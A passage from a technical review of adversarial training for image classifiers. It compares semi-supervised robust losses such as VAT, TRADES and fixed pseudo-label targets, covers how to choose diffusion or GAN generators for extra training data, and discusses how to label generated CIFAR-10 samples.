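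For small σ, the penalty is about ½σ² times the sum of F's eigenvalues, so it averages over all directions rather than measuring the worst one. With ten classes, F has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Random noise with the same ℓ2 length as an attack therefore produces, on average, at most about 1/340 of the worst-case penalty. This is one reason to use far more noise. Carmon and colleagues set σ to 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which gives a typical noise length of about 14, compared with the usual limit of 0.5 for ℓ2 attacks. They use stability training for certified defences, which also add noise at test time.

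### Losses based on pseudo-labels

**Fixed targets.** The other main variant of Uesato and colleagues, UAT-FT, is ordinary adversarial training with the labeller's stored hard pseudo-label ŷ as the target:

$$P_{\text{FT}}=\max_{\delta\in S}\big[-\log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)\big]$$

If the pseudo-label in the logistic example is class 1, the loss on the attacked input is −log 0.668 ≈ 0.403. Most of this loss does not come from the attack, since the loss on the unaltered input is already 0.313.

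Another variant, UAT++, adds the online penalty to the fixed-target loss. It saves computation by reusing the adversarial example from the fixed-target loss in the penalty.

**TRADES on pseudo-labelled inputs.** The TRADES loss separates accuracy from stability:

$$P_{\text{TRADES}}=-\log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The pseudo-label is used only in the first term, which is computed on the unaltered input x. For the second term, the model makes a prediction for x, then PGD starts from a slightly perturbed copy and takes ten steps to increase the divergence between the two predictions. Unlike VAT and online targets, TRADES lets the gradient flow through both predictions, so an update can also reduce the second term by changing the prediction for x.

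Carmon and colleagues use this loss in robust self-training, with β = 6. They point out that the TRADES paper has the arguments of the divergence swapped, while the TRADES code uses the order above. The two versions agree to second order, and in the logistic example they give 0.0092 and 0.0096.

With β = 6, the example's TRADES loss is 0.313 + 6 × 0.0092 ≈ 0.369. If the pseudo-label were wrong, the TRADES loss would be about 1.37 and the fixed-target loss about 1.54. The fixed-target loss would be higher because its attack would increase the loss on the wrong label, pushing the logit up to 1.3. The update would then make the wrong class more likely at the attacked input. The sensitivity term in TRADES doesn't use the label.

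Gowal and colleagues write their objective for generated images with fixed-target cross-entropy, weighting the loss on real images by α and the loss on generated images by 1 − α, but their experiments use TRADES.

### Consistency between neighbouring samples

A generator offers another way to alter an input. It produces each image from a list of random numbers called a latent point, and nearby latent points usually give similar images. Hong, Cha and colleagues, in *Enhancing Classification Accuracy on Limited Data via Unconditional GAN*, train a classifier to give such neighbours the same label. For a generator G, a latent point z and a small random shift η, their basic penalty is

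$$P_{\text{latent}}=c(z)\,\big[-\log p_\theta\big(\hat{y}_z\mid G(z+\eta)\big)\big]$$

where ŷ_z is the class that the current classifier predicts for G(z). The factor c(z) is 1 if the classifier is confident enough about that prediction and 0 otherwise. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw z and shift each of its values at random, by about half the standard deviation of the latent distribution.
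2. Generate both images.
3. Classify G(z) and drop the pair if the confidence is below a threshold. The threshold is at most 0.95, and lower for classes about which the classifier is seldom confident.
4. Use the predicted class as the label for the other image, and add this loss to the ordinary loss on real images with λ = 1.

In the best version, the label comes from whichever image of the pair looks more typical of the training data.

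Hong and colleagues trained both the generator and the classifier on only 500 CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy was 54.54% without generated images, 61.57% with the basic penalty, and 63.22% with the best version. Removing the confidence threshold from the best version lowered accuracy to 52.17%, which is worse than using no generated images. The threshold matters a great deal here because predictions from such a weak classifier are often wrong.

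These are gains in clean accuracy, and Hong and colleagues did not test the classifier under attack. The penalty alone may not protect against attacks. A small shift η changes the image by roughly J_G η, where J_G is the generator's Jacobian, so the penalty flattens predictions only along changes the generator can produce, but an attacker can alter the pixels in any direction within the budget.

The table compares the six losses and the inputs on which researchers tested them.

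| Loss | Target | Altered input | Extra inputs in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | Current prediction, held constant | One-round search | Real images with labels removed; collected images in a modified version |
| Online targets | Current prediction, held constant | PGD | Real images with labels removed; collected images as part of UAT++ |
| Fixed targets | Pseudo-label | PGD | Real images with labels removed; collected images as part of UAT++ |
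| TRADES | Pseudo-label and current prediction | PGD | Collected and generated images |
| Stability training | Current prediction, plus a pseudo-label in self-training | Gaussian noise | Collected images |
| Latent consistency | Current predicted class | Neighbouring generated image | Generated images, clean accuracy only |

### Constant classifiers and the weights λ and β

A constant classifier has a sensitivity penalty of zero, so the objective also needs a term that rewards telling the classes apart. This can be the supervised loss on real inputs or a pseudo-label loss on generated ones.

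The supervised loss does not always stop the network from giving the same prediction for every unlabeled image. Uesato and colleagues found that without a constant copy of the weights or fixed targets, the network learned to give all classes equal probability on these images. Training accuracy was high, but test accuracy stayed close to guessing even on unaltered images. When the gradient flows through both predictions, the network can lower the penalty by directly making its prediction on the unaltered image more uniform. Holding the target constant prevents this.

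Carmon and colleagues let the gradient flow through both predictions on unlabeled images and saw no such collapse. They used 50,000 labeled images, while Uesato and colleagues used 4,000 in their main CIFAR-10 experiments, and the larger supervised term may have prevented the collapse.

The weight β sets the balance between fitting the labels and keeping predictions stable. At β = 0, only the classification loss is left. Suppose that in the logistic example training could adjust the clean and attacked logits separately. The classification term would push the clean logit up with a gradient of 0.269, and the KL term would pull it down towards the attacked logit with a gradient of 0.059β. The two cancel at β ≈ 4.6, so β = 6 would make the clean prediction less confident. The example shows how a large β can reduce clean accuracy, although the effect is less direct in a real network because both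 logits depend on the same parameters.

With online targets, λ plays a similar role. The penalty pushes the attacked logit up with a gradient of 0.063λ, which is 0.31 at λ = 5, the value Uesato and colleagues chose from early experiments. A fixed target gives about the same gradient, 0.33. The online penalty stops pushing once the attacked prediction matches the clean one at 0.731, but the fixed target keeps pushing towards 1 and so also teaches the classifier which class is right.

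Miyato and colleagues left the weight on their penalty at 1 and tuned only ε. For small perturbations, the penalty grows with ε², so doubling ε has the same effect as quadrupling the weight. Tuning only ε suits a method meant to improve ordinary accuracy, but in robust training the threat model fixes ε, so λ or β has to be tuned separately.

### How the losses compare in experiments

Uesato and colleagues compared several losses on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. Their version of VAT took a single gradient-sign step of size ε to suit the ℓ∞ budget. It reached about 39% robust accuracy, 6.4 points below online targets, which reached about 45%. UAT++ reached 54.1%. On SVHN, online targets led VAT by only 1.6 points and did about as well as fixed targets.

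Online targets and this version of VAT minimise the same divergence, so the gap between them comes from the strength of the training attack. Adding fixed pseudo-labels accounted for the remaining nine points on CIFAR-10. With fewer unlabeled images, fixed and online targets performed similarly. The online penalty also limited how well the model fit the training data. Under the same schedule, robust accuracy on the training images reached nearly 100% with fixed targets but stayed below 80% for both variants with an online penalty.

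The comparison by Carmon and colleagues is cleaner. Their VAT-style loss applies the full sensitivity penalty of TRADES to the unlabeled images, with a PGD search, and its only important difference from robust self-training is that it leaves out the pseudo-label classification term on those images. They tested both methods with the collected images and the PGD attack from their main experiment. They also tried adding an entropy term that rewards confident predictions on unlabeled images, which was meant to stop the network from spreading its probability evenly across classes.

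| Network | Loss on the extra images | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-40-2 | No extra images | 52.1% | 81.3% |
| WRN-40-2 | VAT-style | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| WRN-40-2 | VAT-style, entropy weight 0.1 | 52.9% | 77.9% |
| WRN-40-2 | VAT-style, entropy weight 0.6 | 43.4% | 60.0% |
| WRN-40-2 | VAT-style, entropy weight 3.0 | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| WRN-28-10 | VAT-style | 56.5% | 83.2% |
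| WRN-28-10 | TRADES with pseudo-labels | 62.5% | 89.7% |

On the larger network, the pseudo-label term raised robust accuracy by 6.0 points and clean accuracy by 6.5 points. The entropy term was harmful at every weight tested. This may be because a classifier that confidently predicts the same class for every image has both low entropy and low sensitivity, so the entropy term does not rule out a constant answer. Neither holding the target constant, as in the original VAT, nor changing the weight on the unlabeled images affected the final result.

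Carmon and colleagues suggest two reasons why fixed pseudo-labels work better. Their labeller was right on 96.0% of test images, so its labels gave a good direct training signal. A robust classifier never becomes that accurate on clean images, so its own predictions are poorer targets. Both reasons depend on a good labeller, so the advantage could shrink with few labels or a hard dataset.

The choice between fixed-target cross-entropy and TRADES seems to matter much less. Gowal and colleagues describe a gain of 0.93 points as comparable to the gain from TRADES. They also cite earlier work in which plain adversarial training, stopped at the right moment, improved about as much as TRADES.

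Both direct comparisons of online and fixed targets used real photographs. The evidence for using pseudo-labels with generated images comes from those results and from the success of the methods that adopted them. The results could differ with a poor generator, because a labeller trained on real photographs may be less reliable on that generator's images.

### Changes to the KL term

TRADES is still the usual loss for training with diffusion images, and later work has mostly adjusted its KL term or added to it. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, prove that minimising the KL divergence is equivalent to minimising the sum of two simpler losses. Let a_k be the clean logits and b_k the attacked ones, with probabilities p and q. The two losses are

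$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{j,k}p_jp_k\big[(a_j-a_k)-(b_j-b_k)\big]^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\sum_k p_k\log q_k$$

The squared error provides the gradient for the clean logits, with the weights p_j p_k and the attacked logits held constant. The cross-entropy provides the gradient for the attacked logits, with the clean probabilities held constant as soft labels. In the logistic example, the squared error is ½ × 0.731 × 0.269 × 0.3² ≈ 0.0088. This matches the Fisher approximation because both measure the variance of the logit changes under the predicted probabilities.

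The decomposition shows that when a method holds the clean prediction constant, the squared error has no effect on training and only the cross-entropy is left. Cui and colleagues change the loss so that the squared error always contributes a gradient. They also add information from beyond the single example, to treat images in the same class more consistently. They call the result the improved KL loss.

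Huang and colleagues list results for this loss alongside their own addition, which leaves the KL term alone and adds a new one. During robust training, they compare the classifier's internal features for the attacked image with those of a frozen diffusion model:

$$L_{\text{align}}=-\cos\big(g(h_{\text{classifier}}(x+\delta)),\,h_{\text{diffusion}}(x)\big)$$

Here h denotes the features, and g is a small trainable network that converts one kind of feature into the other. The diffusion model receives the unattacked image with a little random noise added. The alignment term has a weight of 1.2. All results in the table are for CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

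| Training | Clean, no generated images (WRN-34-10) | Robust, no generated images | Clean, 20 million generated images (WRN-28-10) | Robust, 20 million generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.62% | 55.27% | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| Improved KL | 85.31% | 57.15% | 92.16% | 67.75% |
| Feature alignment | 89.18% | 57.71% | 93.17% | 67.86% |

The improved KL loss raised robust accuracy by 1.88 points without generated images but by only 0.44 points with 20 million of them, and in the latter case it lowered clean accuracy by 0.28 points. Generated data and a better KL term may partly solve the same problem, overfitting to the training images. With generated data, the improved loss was also slightly less accurate than the baseline under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5 (69.61% versus 70.25%). Feature alignment reached 71.77% in that test and raised clean accuracy both with and without generated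 images. All these differences are small compared with the 12-point gap between the two baselines, although the baselines also differ in network and length of training.

### Training without guessing labels

Pseudo-labels can be wrong, and Wu, Vazelhes and Gu (2023) avoid them in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training without Guessing Labels*. They train the classifier to maximise the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. They count each unlabeled input as both a positive and a negative.

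Unlabeled inputs can be treated as negatives in one AUC and as positives in another because the errors cancel when the two are added. Let π be the unknown share of positives among the unlabeled inputs, and A the true AUC. Comparing labelled positives with unlabeled inputs gives an AUC of (1 − π)A + π/2, because two randomly drawn positives are equally likely to be ranked in either order. Comparing unlabeled inputs with labelled negatives gives πA + (1 − π)/2. The sum is A + ½ for any π, so a classifier that maximises the sum also maximises the true AUC.

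Wu and colleagues combine this objective with adversarial training, using positive, negative and unlabeled examples at each step, and report better robustness against several attacks. The AUC compares two classes, so a ten-class problem such as CIFAR-10 needs an extension or a series of two-class problems. The cancellation also assumes that the unlabeled positives and negatives have the same distributions as the labeled ones. Samples from an imperfect generator would violate that assumption. The method was also designed for unlabeled data in general, not generated samples.

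## Choosing and training the generator

Training with samples from a generator can make a classifier several points more robust than training on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 alone, even when the generator was trained only on those images. Everything in the samples comes from either those images or the generator's design. Some generators help much more than others.

### How samples can help without new observations

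Ordinary adversarial training has no way to use the evidence its training images contain about what lies between them. Liu and Hsieh (*From Adversarial Training to Generative Adversarial Networks*, 2018) measured how steeply the loss changes with the input during training. The slope settled at a low level at training images but kept growing at test images. PGD searches only within the perturbation budget around each training image, so training flattens the predictions there and leaves the space between the images undefended. A generator supplies new points in that space.

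A generator needs assumptions about images to fill the gaps in its training data. Most image generators consist largely of convolutions, which build in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related and that the same pattern can appear anywhere in a picture. Many classifiers share these assumptions but only have to tell ten classes apart. A generator has to reproduce whole images, so it also learns about features that don't affect the label. Where its assumptions are wrong, its samples do the harm that Xing and colleagues describe.

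Zheng, Wu and Li (2023), in *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation*, work out how much an imperfect generator can cost in standard training. For m_S real and m_G generated examples, they bound the gap between training error and true error:

$$\text{gap}\;\lesssim\;\frac{m_G}{m_S+m_G}\,M\,d_{\text{TV}}(D,D_G)\;+\;\text{terms that vanish as } m_G \text{ grows}$$

M is the largest possible loss. The total variation distance d_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the real distribution D and the generator's distribution D_G give to the same set of images. With a million generated images and 50,000 real ones, the generated fraction is 0.95, so nearly the whole distance counts, and drawing more samples can't reduce it. For GANs, Zheng and colleagues conclude that generated data does not make the error fall faster as the training set grows. It can still improve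 the guarantee by a constant factor when the training set is small and the classifier overfits badly, as in adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

### What a generator must get right

Gowal and colleagues ask when a robust classifier trained only on generated samples and pseudo-labels would match one trained on the true distribution with true labels. Their answer depends on the classifier's capacity, or how complicated a function it can fit. An image is realistic here if the true distribution can produce it.

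- **Accurate labeller (any capacity).** The labeller gives the right class to every realistic image. When it is wrong, robust training spreads the wrong label over the whole neighbourhood of the image.
- **Accurate distribution (limited capacity).** The generator produces each kind of realistic image as often as it really occurs. Otherwise the classifier spends capacity on images that hardly matter and fits the important ones less well.
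- **No conflicting samples (unlimited capacity).** The generator never produces an image that lies within the perturbation budget of a realistic one but gets a different label from the labeller. Such a sample would be an adversarial example against the labeller. Training would demand two different predictions in one neighbourhood, which no robust classifier can give. Gowal and colleagues consider such accidents unlikely, since even attacks that search for these images without access to the weights need thousands of queries.
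- **Coverage (unlimited capacity).** The generator has some chance of producing images in every region of realistic images. If it misses a region, nothing in the training controls the predictions there.

When the classifier has limited capacity, training on generated data is the same problem as training on real data if the labeller and the generator's distribution are both accurate. The generator can be much worse if the classifier has unlimited capacity. As long as no samples conflict, such a classifier can reach zero robust error on the generated images, and therefore on all realistic images if the generator covers them. How often each image appears doesn't matter, because the classifier never has to give up accuracy on one image to fit another.

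These conditions describe a sufficient generator, but they don't explain how 50,000 images could produce one. They also assume an endless supply of samples.

Gowal and colleagues tested the role of coverage using BigGAN samples in place of real images. They took 99% of the training samples from a crude Gaussian model and 1% from BigGAN, and tested on 10,000 new BigGAN images. Robust accuracy rose as the 1% included more of the ten classes, especially for large networks. With all ten classes included, a WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points ahead of the much smaller ResNet-18. Network size mattered much less when most of the training samples came from BigGAN. A large classifier can therefore partly make up for a poor generator, provided that the generator covers every class.

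The labeller does not have to be perfect either. A WRN-28-10 trained with DDPM samples reached 60.73% robust accuracy when the labeller's accuracy was 95.68%, and 58.15% when it was 74.47%.

### A Gaussian fit and four image generators

Gowal and colleagues also tested the crude Gaussian model on real test images. For each class, they reduced each of the 5,000 training images to 200 coordinates by principal component analysis and computed the mean and covariance. They then drew 100,000 random points from the matching Gaussian and converted them back into images. These images are very blurry, but adding them raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 55.37% when 80% of each batch was real. Every share of real images between 50% and 90% gave some gain.

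Gowal and colleagues attribute the gain to coverage. Strictly speaking, the Gaussian fit does not meet the coverage condition, because its samples use only 200 of the 3,072 dimensions for each class, and real images have details outside those 200. The gain is also small, given that ten baseline runs varied by ±0.39 points.

They repeated the test with four image generators: BigGAN, StyleGAN2, DDPM and the very deep variational autoencoder (VDVAE). Each supplied one million samples, mixed with the real images in whatever proportion worked best. The attack combined AutoAttack and MultiTargeted at ε = 8/255. The table also includes mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels.

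| Samples | FID | Nearest image is a training image | Nearest is a test image | Nearest is another sample | Coverage of test set | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 7.71 | 90.34% | 3.91% | 5.75% | 45.61% | – |
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 12.24% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 33.76% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 39.06% | 55.99% |
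| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 48.29% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 49.10% | 60.73% |

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the mean and covariance of the features that Inception, a standard image classifier, computes for real and generated images. A lower value means a closer match. StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM, but classifiers trained with its samples had 2.56 points lower robust accuracy.

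The other columns come from a nearest-neighbour test:

1. Take 10,000 training images, 10,000 test images and 10,000 samples, and reduce the Inception features of each to 100 coordinates.
2. For each sample, find the closest of the other 29,999 images and note which set it belongs to. These shares measure complementarity. Samples from the true distribution would have a third of their nearest neighbours in each set.
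3. For each sample, find the closest test image, and count how many different test images turn up. Their share of the test set is the coverage. If every sample were closest to the same test image, coverage would be 0.01%. The real training images cover 52.27% of the test set.

Mixup fails this test because a blend of two training images usually stays close to one of them. Its images cover 90.43% of the training set but less of the test set than StyleGAN2 or DDPM samples do, so they mostly fall where training already makes the classifier robust. Mixup still has a better FID than BigGAN. A generator that copied its training images would have an almost perfect FID, even though the nearest neighbour of every sample would be a training image.

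The measures rank the generators well but are less informative about other kinds of extra data. Rebuffi and colleagues found that mixup raised robust accuracy by 0.91 points from the same baseline when they also averaged the network's weights during training, about the same gain as from the Gaussian fit. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, reached 57.50%, higher than with the BigGAN samples, even though 84% of its images had their nearest neighbour in the training set.

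Slightly more StyleGAN2 samples are closest to training images than to test images. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the model has therefore memorised some of its training set, but with 10,000 samples, chance alone would produce a difference of that size about one time in five. StyleGAN2 samples are also closest to each other more often than DDPM samples are, a clearer difference that suggests less variety.

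The lack of variety is easier to see when a classifier is trained without any real images. A classifier trained only on BigGAN samples resisted attack on about 95% of new BigGAN images but on only 43.34% of real test images. Training only on DDPM samples gave 58.43% robust accuracy on real images, higher than training only on the 50,000 real images, and robust accuracy on new DDPM images differed by less than six points. Rebuffi and colleagues found that, among DDPM, BigGAN and VDVAE, only DDPM samples prevented robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls while the training loss keeps improving.

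### A distance based on attacks

Sehwag and colleagues derive a measure for choosing a generator from a theorem about how robustness carries over between distributions. They define the average robustness Rob(h, D) of a classifier h as the average distance from an image drawn from D to the nearest input that h misclassifies. If the real distribution D and the generated distribution D̃ contain the classes in equal shares, then

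$$\big|\,\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\,\big|\;\le\;\mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D)$$

The conditional Wasserstein distance, cwd, is the smallest average distance that the images of each class must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, averaged over the classes. The inequality holds because moving an image by some distance changes its distance to the nearest misclassified input by at most that amount. If average robustness is 1.0 on generated images and cwd is 0.3, average robustness on real images is at least 0.7. The theorem concerns average distances, so it doesn't directly give robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation size.

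Nobody can reliably compute this distance from samples of images, so Sehwag and colleagues use a substitute called ARC. They train a discriminator to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker alters both within a budget ε. As ε grows, its accuracy falls towards 50%, and it falls sooner when the two distributions are close. ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line:

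$$\mathrm{ARC}(D,\tilde D)=\int_0^\infty\big(\mathrm{Racc}^*_\varepsilon(D,\tilde D)-\tfrac12\big)\,d\varepsilon$$

where Racc* is the accuracy of the best possible discriminator under attack. Suppose all real images were one point and all generated images another, a distance d apart. The discriminator would be perfect until ε reached d/2, when the attacker could move both to the midpoint. The area would then be ½ × d/2 = d/4.

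Without the attacker, discrimination is useless for comparing generators, because a small four-layer network could tell every generator's samples from real images with nearly 100% accuracy. The total variation distance between generated and real images must therefore be close to its maximum of 1, which makes the bound of Zheng and colleagues almost uninformative for image generators. A distance that measures how far images have to move can still distinguish between the generators.

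Sehwag and colleagues tested ARC on DDPM and six GANs. For each generator, they adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on a million generated samples, without real images, and measured its accuracy under AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 test set.

| Generator | Robust accuracy on real images | FID | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 53.1% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
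| E2GAN | 39.6% | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 12.61 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 4.61 | 1.55 |

Training on the 50,000 real images gave 48.7%. ARC ranks all seven generators correctly, while FID ranks StyleGAN first and WGAN-ALP last.

The theory supports ARC less firmly than these results do. Sehwag and colleagues prove that cwd is at least 4 × ARC, so a large ARC implies a large distance, but a small ARC does not guarantee a small one. ARC also ignores labels, so a generator that labeled all its ship images "frog" could still score well. It also requires a separate adversarially trained discriminator for every value of ε. Training one small classifier on the samples and testing it on held-out real images may take less compute, and it measures the benefit directly.

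### Early work with GANs

Researchers tried GANs in robust training before diffusion models were good enough for this use. Liu and Hsieh trained a GAN whose discriminator also classified images, and attacked the real images during training. They then fine-tuned the discriminator as a classifier on real and generated images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 57.43% at a budget of about 5/255 and 30.25% at about 10/255, which is 3.69 and 6.67 points higher than with ordinary adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 0.35 points lower. The method changes the training procedure as well as the data, so the generated images may not account for the whole gain.

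Other GAN defences placed the generator in front of the classifier at test time to remove perturbations. Many of these failed against later attacks because their apparent robustness came from obfuscated gradients, which give an attack no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist. In *Improving Global Adversarial Robustness Generalization With Adversarially Trained GAN*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021) addressed this by attacking the generator and classifier together during training. Their generator turns one image into another and also serves as data augmentation. They report better robustness than ordinary adversarial training on three small datasets. Unlike a classifier trained on stored samples, theirs still needs the generator at test time.

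Results with later GANs depend on the setup. Gowal and colleagues gained 3.73 points from StyleGAN2 samples with a tuned mixing ratio. When Sehwag and colleagues added StyleGAN samples to the training of a WRN-34-10, robust accuracy fell from 53.1% to 52.5%, while DDPM samples raised it to 60.6%. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, GAN and DDPM samples gave nearly the same result (63.1% and 63.4%).

### A newer diffusion model

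*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) replaced DDPM with EDM and kept the rest of the procedure almost unchanged. With a million samples and the same batch size and training length, a WRN-28-10 reached 63.96% robust accuracy and 91.43% clean accuracy, compared with the 60.73% and 87.33% that Rebuffi and colleagues reached with DDPM samples.

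The two results differ in more than the generator. Rebuffi and colleagues also used CutMix, and their DDPM was unconditional, while Wang and colleagues used a class-conditional EDM and took the labels from it. To test how much image quality matters, Wang and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps per image, with and without class conditioning. For each setting, they trained a WRN-28-10 on a million samples for half as long as in the comparison with DDPM.

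| Denoising steps | FID, class-conditional | Robust accuracy | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a lower FID leads to better robustness. This holds when class-conditional and unconditional samples are considered separately, and 20 steps worked best for both. But the class-conditional samples with an FID of 2.48 gave better robustness than the unconditional ones with an FID of 1.96, perhaps because their labels were more accurate.

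Poor images also helped more than one might expect. The same network reached 54.37% without generated data. The five-step images added 3.4 points to that, compared with 9 for the best images. The five-step images had a far worse FID than the BigGAN samples, which added only 1.55 points in Gowal and colleagues' experiments.

For CIFAR-100 and SVHN, Wang and colleagues trained EDM themselves on the training images and kept the version with the lowest FID. On CIFAR-100, that FID was 2.09, compared with 5.58 for the DDPM of Gowal and colleagues. With a million generated samples, Wang and colleagues reached 35.65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, while Rebuffi and colleagues had reached 32.06% with twice as much training.

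### Using the diffusion model's features

A diffusion model can also help a classifier directly, through the feature alignment term that Huang and colleagues add to the robust loss. On CIFAR, they use the same EDM that generated the samples. They give it each image with its label, take features from the middle of the network, and average them over all positions in the image.

After training, the classifier runs without the diffusion model. The extra computation adds about 4% to training time on CIFAR. All results below use generated images, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches.

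| Dataset and network | Generated images | Clean accuracy, without → with alignment | Robust accuracy, without → with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% → 92.32% | 63.35% → 64.09% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 68.34% → 69.85% | 35.72% → 36.27% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 | 1 million | 68.53% → 69.95% | 36.52% → 37.43% |

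The gains in robust accuracy are consistent but under one point. On CIFAR-10 with a million images, alignment improved it slightly more than doubling the length of training, which gave 63.96%.

Alignment to the diffusion model's features also works without any generated images. It raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, even though the diffusion model was trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifier. A control experiment suggests that the gain comes from generative training. Huang and colleagues trained the same network design on the same noisy inputs, but to classify instead of to remove noise. Aligning to this network's features lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.62%.

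### Does image quality explain the gains?

Huang and colleagues suggest that image quality may not be the main reason generated images help. They kept only the directions in which a classifier's features vary most and counted how many the classifier needed to retain 99% of its clean accuracy. A classifier adversarially trained on real images needed 14 directions. Adding generated images reduced the number to 11, while alignment without generated images raised it to 42. Generated images thus seem to concentrate the information about classes in fewer directions. Huang and colleagues connect this with an earlier finding that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones.

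This evidence is indirect, and the paper presents the idea only as a viewpoint. The drop from 14 to 11 is small, and the experiment did not vary image quality. Easy images can't be the whole explanation, because BigGAN samples are very easy to classify robustly but help little.

The experiment with denoising steps is a more direct test, and it shows that quality matters when images are bad. Increasing the number of steps from five to ten raised robust accuracy by five points. Beyond ten steps, the remaining differences in FID corresponded to about half a point of robust accuracy. But FID combines the realism of individual images with the variety of the whole set, and using fewer steps may reduce both. The comparison of StyleGAN2 with DDPM suggests that variety matters more once the images are reasonably realistic.

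FID is most useful for comparing versions or settings of the same diffusion model. When comparing different kinds of generator, it is safer to test each one with a small classifier. On Gowal and colleagues' hardware, adversarial training took 22 minutes for a ResNet-18, compared with two and a half hours for a WRN-28-10.

### Checks before using a generator

**Coverage by class.** An unconditional generator may produce some classes rarely, so it is worth counting the pseudo-labels in an unselected batch of samples. Gowal and colleagues kept drawing DDPM samples until they had 100,000 per class. Even with equal counts, the images in a class may still all look alike, so the nearest-neighbour coverage is worth computing for each class separately. Coverage depends on the number of images and the features used, so it is best compared with that of real images in the same test.

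To test whether a generator copies its training images, one can count how many of its samples are closest to a training image and how many are closest to a held-out real image, using equally large sets of both. If clearly more samples are closest to training images, that suggests copying, and looking at the closest pairs shows whether they are the same picture. The held-out images should be set aside before training the generator and should not come from the test set, because using the test set to choose a generator would make the final results look too good.

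**Outside data.** A generator trained on additional images adds information from outside the original dataset, so results obtained with it do not belong in a comparison of methods without external data. Rebuffi and colleagues confirmed with the creators of the DDPM and VDVAE models they had downloaded that the models were trained only on CIFAR-10.

The generator's training data can have a large effect on robust accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a WRN-28-10 trained without generated data reached 21.56% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues raised this to 23.40% with data from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet, and to 31.30% with data from one trained on all of ImageNet. About four-fifths of the larger gain depended on the generator's access to more images. For feature alignment, Huang and colleagues also tried Stable Diffusion, a public model trained on a separate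 and much larger collection. It improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.25 points, less than the EDM trained on CIFAR-10 itself did.

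## Labelling the generated samples and choosing which to keep

The label for a generated image can come from a labeller or, if the generator is class-conditional, from the class the user requested. Both kinds of label are sometimes wrong, but robust training tolerates more wrong labels than standard training does.

### Requested classes and pseudo-labels

Gowal and colleagues labelled their DDPM samples with a standard-trained WRN-28-10. Its test accuracy was 95.68% on CIFAR-10 and 96.54% on SVHN, but only 79.98% on CIFAR-100. If the classifier was equally accurate on generated images, about one in five CIFAR-100 pseudo-labels was wrong. Training on the samples still raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.48 points.

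Wang and colleagues labelled each sample with the class requested from the generator. This removes the labeller's errors, but the generator may produce a dog when asked for a cat. Their class-conditional samples gave better robustness and clean accuracy than unconditional ones, even with a worse FID. Clean accuracy was 90.96% with class-conditional samples made in ten steps and 89.76% with the best unconditional ones. Better labels are a plausible reason, although labelling the same images both ways would be a cleaner test.

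Label smoothing is a simple way to turn hard labels from either source into soft ones. It spreads a fixed share of the probability evenly over all classes, regardless of the image. With ten classes and a share of 0.1, the labelled class keeps 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. In tests by Wang and colleagues with a million EDM samples, a share of 0.1 raised robust accuracy from 62.83% to 63.35% and clean accuracy from 90.40% to 91.12%. With a share of 0.4, the gain in robust accuracy almost disappeared.

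Random label errors may do little harm, by the same arithmetic. Suppose 9% of the labels are wrong and the errors fall evenly on the other nine classes. The average target is then 0.91 for the right class and 0.01 for each of the others, as with smoothing. The classification term in TRADES is linear in the target, so over a large set random errors and smoothing have the same effect on that term, unless the network memorises individual labels. Systematic errors, such as labelling most small dogs as cats, do not average out.

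### How accurate the labeller has to be

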